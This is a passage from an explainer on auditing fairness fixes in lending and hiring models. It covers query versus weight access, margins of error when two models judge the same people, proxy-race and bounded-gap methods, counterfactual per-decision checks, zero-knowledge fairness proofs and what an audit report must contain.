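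Casper and colleagues argue that querying a system is not enough to audit it. Nobody can try every possible input, so the result depends on which ones the auditor picks. A system can also pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning. They want auditors who are judging an attempted fix to have detailed information about it, such as the data used for it and the model's weights before and after.

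Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access, the ability to query a model, as the minimum because it gives direct evidence about the model in use. Training data and training code give only indirect evidence, since the same data or code can produce many different models. They compare querying a model to crash-testing a car, and having access to its weights to crash-testing the car and inspecting every part. They accept that queries cannot show whether the developers followed good practice or what they intended.

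Reading the code can expose a problem that would take many queries to find. Around 2017, one formula behind Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". This amplified posts that made people angry, which were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The company did not notice the effect until 2019. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company reconsider.

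For bias mitigation, the two positions are compatible. An auditor can count changed decisions from outputs alone, but cannot retrain a model by querying it. Much of the evidence Casper and colleagues cite concerns attacks on large image and language models. It applies less to a lender's model with 15 columns, where the records of real applicants already cover most of the inputs that matter. An audited party may also behave differently when it knows it is being tested.

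### Why both models should judge the same people

Suppose a lender's test data include 400 women and 900 men, and each model accepts about half of each group. A yes-or-no decision with a 50% chance of acceptance has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A group's acceptance rate has this variance divided by the group's size, and the variances of the two groups add up in the gap:

standard error of the gap = √(0.25/400 + 0.25/900) = 0.030

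If the auditor tests the original model on one sample and the mitigated model on a separate sample of the same size, each gap has its own error. The variance of the change in the gap is therefore twice as large:

95% margin = 1.96 × √(2 × (0.25/400 + 0.25/900)) = 0.083, or about 8 points

Now suppose that both models judge the same people. Give each person a 1 if only the mitigated model accepts them, −1 if only the original does, and 0 if the decision stays the same. The average of these numbers in a group is the change in its acceptance rate. If a tenth of the decisions change, a tenth of the squared numbers are 1 and the rest are 0, so the variance is at most 0.10:

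95% margin = 1.96 × √(0.10/400 + 0.10/900) = 0.037, or about 4 points

If the gap narrows by 6 points, the interval for the change runs from about −2 to 14 when the two models are tested on separate samples, and from about 2 to 10 when they are tested on the same people. Only the second interval excludes zero and so shows that the gap differs between the models. To get the smaller margin from separate samples, the auditor would need five times as many people in each, or 2,000 women and 4,500 men. The advantage of using the same people shrinks as more decisions change between the models, and disappears if half of them do.

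Both margins cover only the luck of who is in the test data. They do not cover the randomness of training.

### Repeated training and subgroups

Training 20 original and 20 mitigated models, as in the example of Anna and Ben, shows how much the randomness of training affects the results. A developer who will not share code can run this test and hand over only the outputs, though the auditor then has to trust the developer's runs. With 20 models of each kind, the margin of error for one person's chance of acceptance is up to 22 percentage points, so the auditor can identify only people whose chances changed greatly.

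Subgroup results need a similar baseline. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* compares several mitigation methods on four prediction tasks from US census surveys. In 69.9% of the cases where a method narrowed a gap by race or by sex by at least one point, results got worse for groups defined by both attributes, such as Black women. Results counted as worse if the gap between these groups widened or accuracy fell in the group with the lowest accuracy. But retraining the unmitigated model with another seed and applying the same test gave a figure of 55.0%.

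Group thresholds had the worst figure, at 94.2%. However, only 1.7% of those cases kept accuracy within one point of the unmitigated model, the study's limit for recommending a method under its main rule. Among these, the figure was 61.7%, which the study could not distinguish from the baseline. The 94.2% therefore comes mostly from models that an auditor following that rule would reject. In those models, accuracy fell by 13.3 points for both the whole population and the worst-off subgroup.

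Small subgroups limit what an audit can detect. If a tenth of the decisions change in a subgroup of 40 people, the margin of error for the change in the acceptance rate is about 10 percentage points. The auditor should list such groups as too small to judge instead of dropping them.

### Measuring again after deployment

In Amsterdam, nobody could tell whether the reweighing or a change in the applicants had reversed the bias. A city or lender can avoid this problem by also running the original model on new applications while the mitigated model makes the decisions. The auditor can then compare both models' outputs for the same applicants. A lender will still have no repayment records for applicants it refused.

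The auditor also has to decide who bears the burden of proof. In the example with 400 women and 900 men, the margin of error for the gap itself is about 6 points. If the measured gap is 4 points, the true gap could be from about −2 to 10 points. A regulator who presumes that the lender treats both groups equally has no grounds to object, but one who requires proof that the gap is below 5 points cannot approve the model. Cen and Alur compare the starting assumption of a statistical test to a legal presumption, which puts the burden on whoever wants to overturn it. The plan should state which presumption applies, because the same data can lead to either verdict.

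### When nobody recorded the protected attribute

Many companies know the race or sex of only some applicants, or of none. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* tests how this affects the choice of a mitigation method. The study hid protected attributes from the methods and checked whether an automatic rule still recommended the same method. The recommendation changed in 37.3% of cases, but it changed in 53.8% when the study reran the whole audit with complete data and another seed, which also changed some of the people in the sample.

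With no protected attributes, the recommendation changed in 60.2% of cases. Reweighing then has no groups to weight, so it reproduces the unmitigated model exactly, and the rule often switched between identical models with different names. Counting identical models as one lowers the figure to 43.7%.

Missing data affected the choice of method less than one might expect. But the study measured the results using everyone's race and sex, so it provides no evidence about audits where the auditor has to guess them.

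Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove that an auditor who has only substitutes for race, such as surnames and addresses, usually cannot calculate the exact gap between racial groups but can calculate the range in which it must lie. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two neighbourhoods, and the lender approves 600 in the first and 800 in the second. The auditor estimates from census data that 90% of applicants in the first are Black and 10% white, with the shares reversed in the second.

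1. In the first neighbourhood, the 100 white applicants received between 0 and 100 approvals, so the Black applicants received between 500 and 600.
2. In the second, the 100 Black applicants received between 0 and 100.
3. Altogether, the lender approved between 500 and 700 of the 1,000 Black applicants. The rest of the 1,400 approvals, between 700 and 900, went to the 1,000 white applicants.
4. The gap is therefore somewhere between 0 and 40 points.

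If the neighbourhoods were 95% Black and 95% white, the range would be 10 to 30 points. The auditor could then conclude that the lender approves Black applicants less often, but could not tell exactly how much less often.

Ranges are least helpful for the small number of decisions that mitigation changes. If a mitigated model approves 60 more people in the first neighbourhood, all 60 could be among the neighbourhood's 100 white applicants. The auditor would know how many people gained, but not whether any of them were Black.

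Many audits instead treat the guesses as facts. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, show why this can mislead even when most guesses are right. Suppose a lender approves 50% of Black and 80% of white applicants. An auditor guesses that 200 people are Black, of whom 160 are, and that 800 are white, of whom 760 are. The guesses are right for 92% of people, but each guessed group is a mixture:

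- guessed Black: 0.80 × 50% + 0.20 × 80% = 56%
- guessed white: 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 50% = 78.5%

The measured gap is 22.5 points instead of 30. This calculation assumes that wrong guesses are unrelated to approvals, which is often untrue. A Black applicant in a wealthy, mostly white area is more likely to have their race guessed wrong and may also be more likely to get a loan. Xin and colleagues compared guesses with the race that North Carolina voters reported, using local car insurance prices as the outcome. The errors varied with an area's racial makeup and wealth, and could make a disparity look smaller or larger than it was. Earlier studies of lending also found errors in both directions.

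Authorities differ on whether to allow guesses about people's race. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau guessed borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses in the analysis that led to a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans, according to Kallus and colleagues. New York City's rules for hiring audits forbid inferred data, as Cen and Alur point out, so applicants who do not state their race are left out of the racial comparison. This prevents wrong guesses but makes the result depend on who chose to answer.

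A company can also combine its own data with a census. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that knows applicants' savings and occupations and uses the census to see how occupation relates to ethnicity. The method finds the possible relationships among savings, occupation and ethnicity that fit both sources and calculates the gap for each one. In 25,000 simulated cases, the resulting range always contained the true gap. The average of the range was correct across all cases taken together, but in a single case it typically missed the true gap by many points (the errors had a spread of about ±15), so an auditor should report the whole range. The tests used only three yes-or-no variables, and the computation grows exponentially as variables are added.

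### Auditing one decision at a time

Group figures cannot tell a rejected applicant whether a protected attribute changed the decision. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tests this with two queries per person:

1. Score the candidate with the real data.
2. Replace the protected attributes, and any features treated as stand-ins for them, with the values of a reference group. Leave the rest unchanged and score the candidate again.
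3. Flag the decision if only one of the two scores is above the threshold.

One person in the Adult data scored 28.1 points, below the threshold. With the reference values, the score was 66.3, enough to advance. The flag shows that the model decides differently when those inputs change. It does not prove unlawful discrimination or show what would have happened if the person had belonged to another group, since their education and work history might also have been different.

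Barach trained a model on the Adult dataset and flagged 8.0% of its decisions. Only 0.9% of all decisions were rejections that would have become acceptances, so most flags concerned people who were accepted with their real attributes but would have been rejected with the reference values. Counting every flag as a harmed applicant would overstate the harm about ninefold. Barach also reports that the size of the score change identifies flagged decisions very well, which is unsurprising because the same two scores determine the flag.

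A model with no flagged decisions can still have a large gap in acceptance rates between groups. Reversing every flagged decision raised women's acceptance rate from 8% of the men's rate to 45%. That is still far below the 80% threshold of the US "four-fifths rule", a common test for adverse impact. Features such as education and working hours accounted for the remaining gap.

An auditor can run this test on the original and mitigated models, with four queries per person, to see whether mitigation reduced the number of people whom the model rejects because of a protected attribute. If mitigation sets a separate threshold for each group, though, the test will flag some of the people it was meant to help, because they pass their own group's threshold but would fail the other group's.

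### Proving a gap without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company convince an auditor that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. The company first publishes a "commitment" to its model and another to its test data. These are codes that hide the model and the data but ensure that the company cannot swap either later. The company then calculates the gap and produces a proof that the committed model gives this gap on the committed data. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the model or the data.

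Researchers have built several such systems. Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) tested *ZK-SR117* on real US mortgage applications. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's weights and statistics about each group instead of individual records. For example, suppose a score adds 0.3 for a steady job and 0.2 for a long-held address. If the share of people with a steady job is 10 percentage points higher in one group, and the share with a long-held address is 20 points higher, that group's average score is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.07 higher. For neural networks, *FairZK* gives an upper limit on the difference instead of an exact figure.

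*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) also covers decisions about real clients. The company first adjusts its model by post-processing and proves that the result is fair on a test set. Later, the auditor checks a random sample of the decisions that clients received.

| System | What it certifies | Largest test | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ZK-SR117 | The gap in acceptance rates on a sample of records | 32,768 applications in 32 proofs, each under 4 seconds | Whether the records are correct |
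| FairZK | A limit on the gap for any population that fits the stated group statistics | A model with 47 million parameters, in 343 seconds | How far the real gap is below the limit, and whether future applicants fit the statistics |
| OATH | That the gap is within a set limit, on test data and for real clients, with the same model | A model with 42.5 million parameters, in about 10 seconds per decision | Whether the chosen measure and limit are suitable |

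A proof confirms that a calculation was done correctly, but not that the data were sound. Uddin and colleagues found this when an extreme placeholder value in the mortgage records distorted the gap. They fixed the problem and published their cleaning rule, but a company that overlooked such a value could obtain a valid proof of a wrong number. Their system also covers only two of the nine checks they derived from US guidance on banks' models, and the planned safeguard against a bank choosing favourable records is partly built.

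All three systems certify the fairness of one model, so a company could close its gap by levelling down and still get a valid certificate. In principle, the company could provide more useful evidence for an audit of mitigation by committing to both the original and the mitigated model and proving how many people in each group gained or lost.

Secure hardware is a faster alternative. The company runs the test inside a protected chip, which confirms that the agreed program ran. Uddin and colleagues note that the auditor then has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and that researchers have broken such protections.

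### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Protected attributes are sensitive, but an auditor does not need names and often does not need individual records. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement similar to Amsterdam's, in which the developer gives auditors an imitation of the model and data. The auditors write their tests on the imitation, and the developer runs them on the real system. Totals can still expose someone, for example if only one woman over 60 applied. The public report can merge such small groups, and a regulator can keep the full table.

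Trade secrecy is a better reason to protect code and weights than to withhold counts of changed decisions. In 2021, Google told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They propose that auditors work in secure rooms at the company, under confidentiality and conflict-of-interest rules like those for financial auditors. Inspectors already visit nuclear sites on similar terms. Companies also already risk leaks through their employees, who know the secrets and whom competitors regularly try to hire.

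The resources an auditor needs depend on the step. Running two models on the same people takes little computation. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* proposes disclosures that require only one extra run with a different seed and calculations on data the institution already holds. Where repeated training is impractical, the auditor can compare versions that the developer has already trained, but should state that the audit cannot fully separate the effects of mitigation from those of retraining.

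Current practice is also slow. Uddin and colleagues describe the exchange of validation documents between US banks and their examiners as manual work that takes roughly three months.

### What a report must contain

1. The dated plan, with the formula for the fairness measure, the groups, the test data and any later changes.
2. The access the auditor had, and which figures the auditor could not check.
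3. Every version the developer tried, and the rule for choosing among them.
4. For each group and true outcome, the number of people whom both models accept, only the original accepts, only the mitigated model accepts, and neither accepts.
5. Margins of error, and the number of decisions that change after retraining without mitigation.
6. Results for subgroups, including a list of those too small to judge.
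7. How the auditor determined each person's group, how many people's groups are unknown, and the range of gaps that fits the data.
8. Results after deployment, and the date of the next check.
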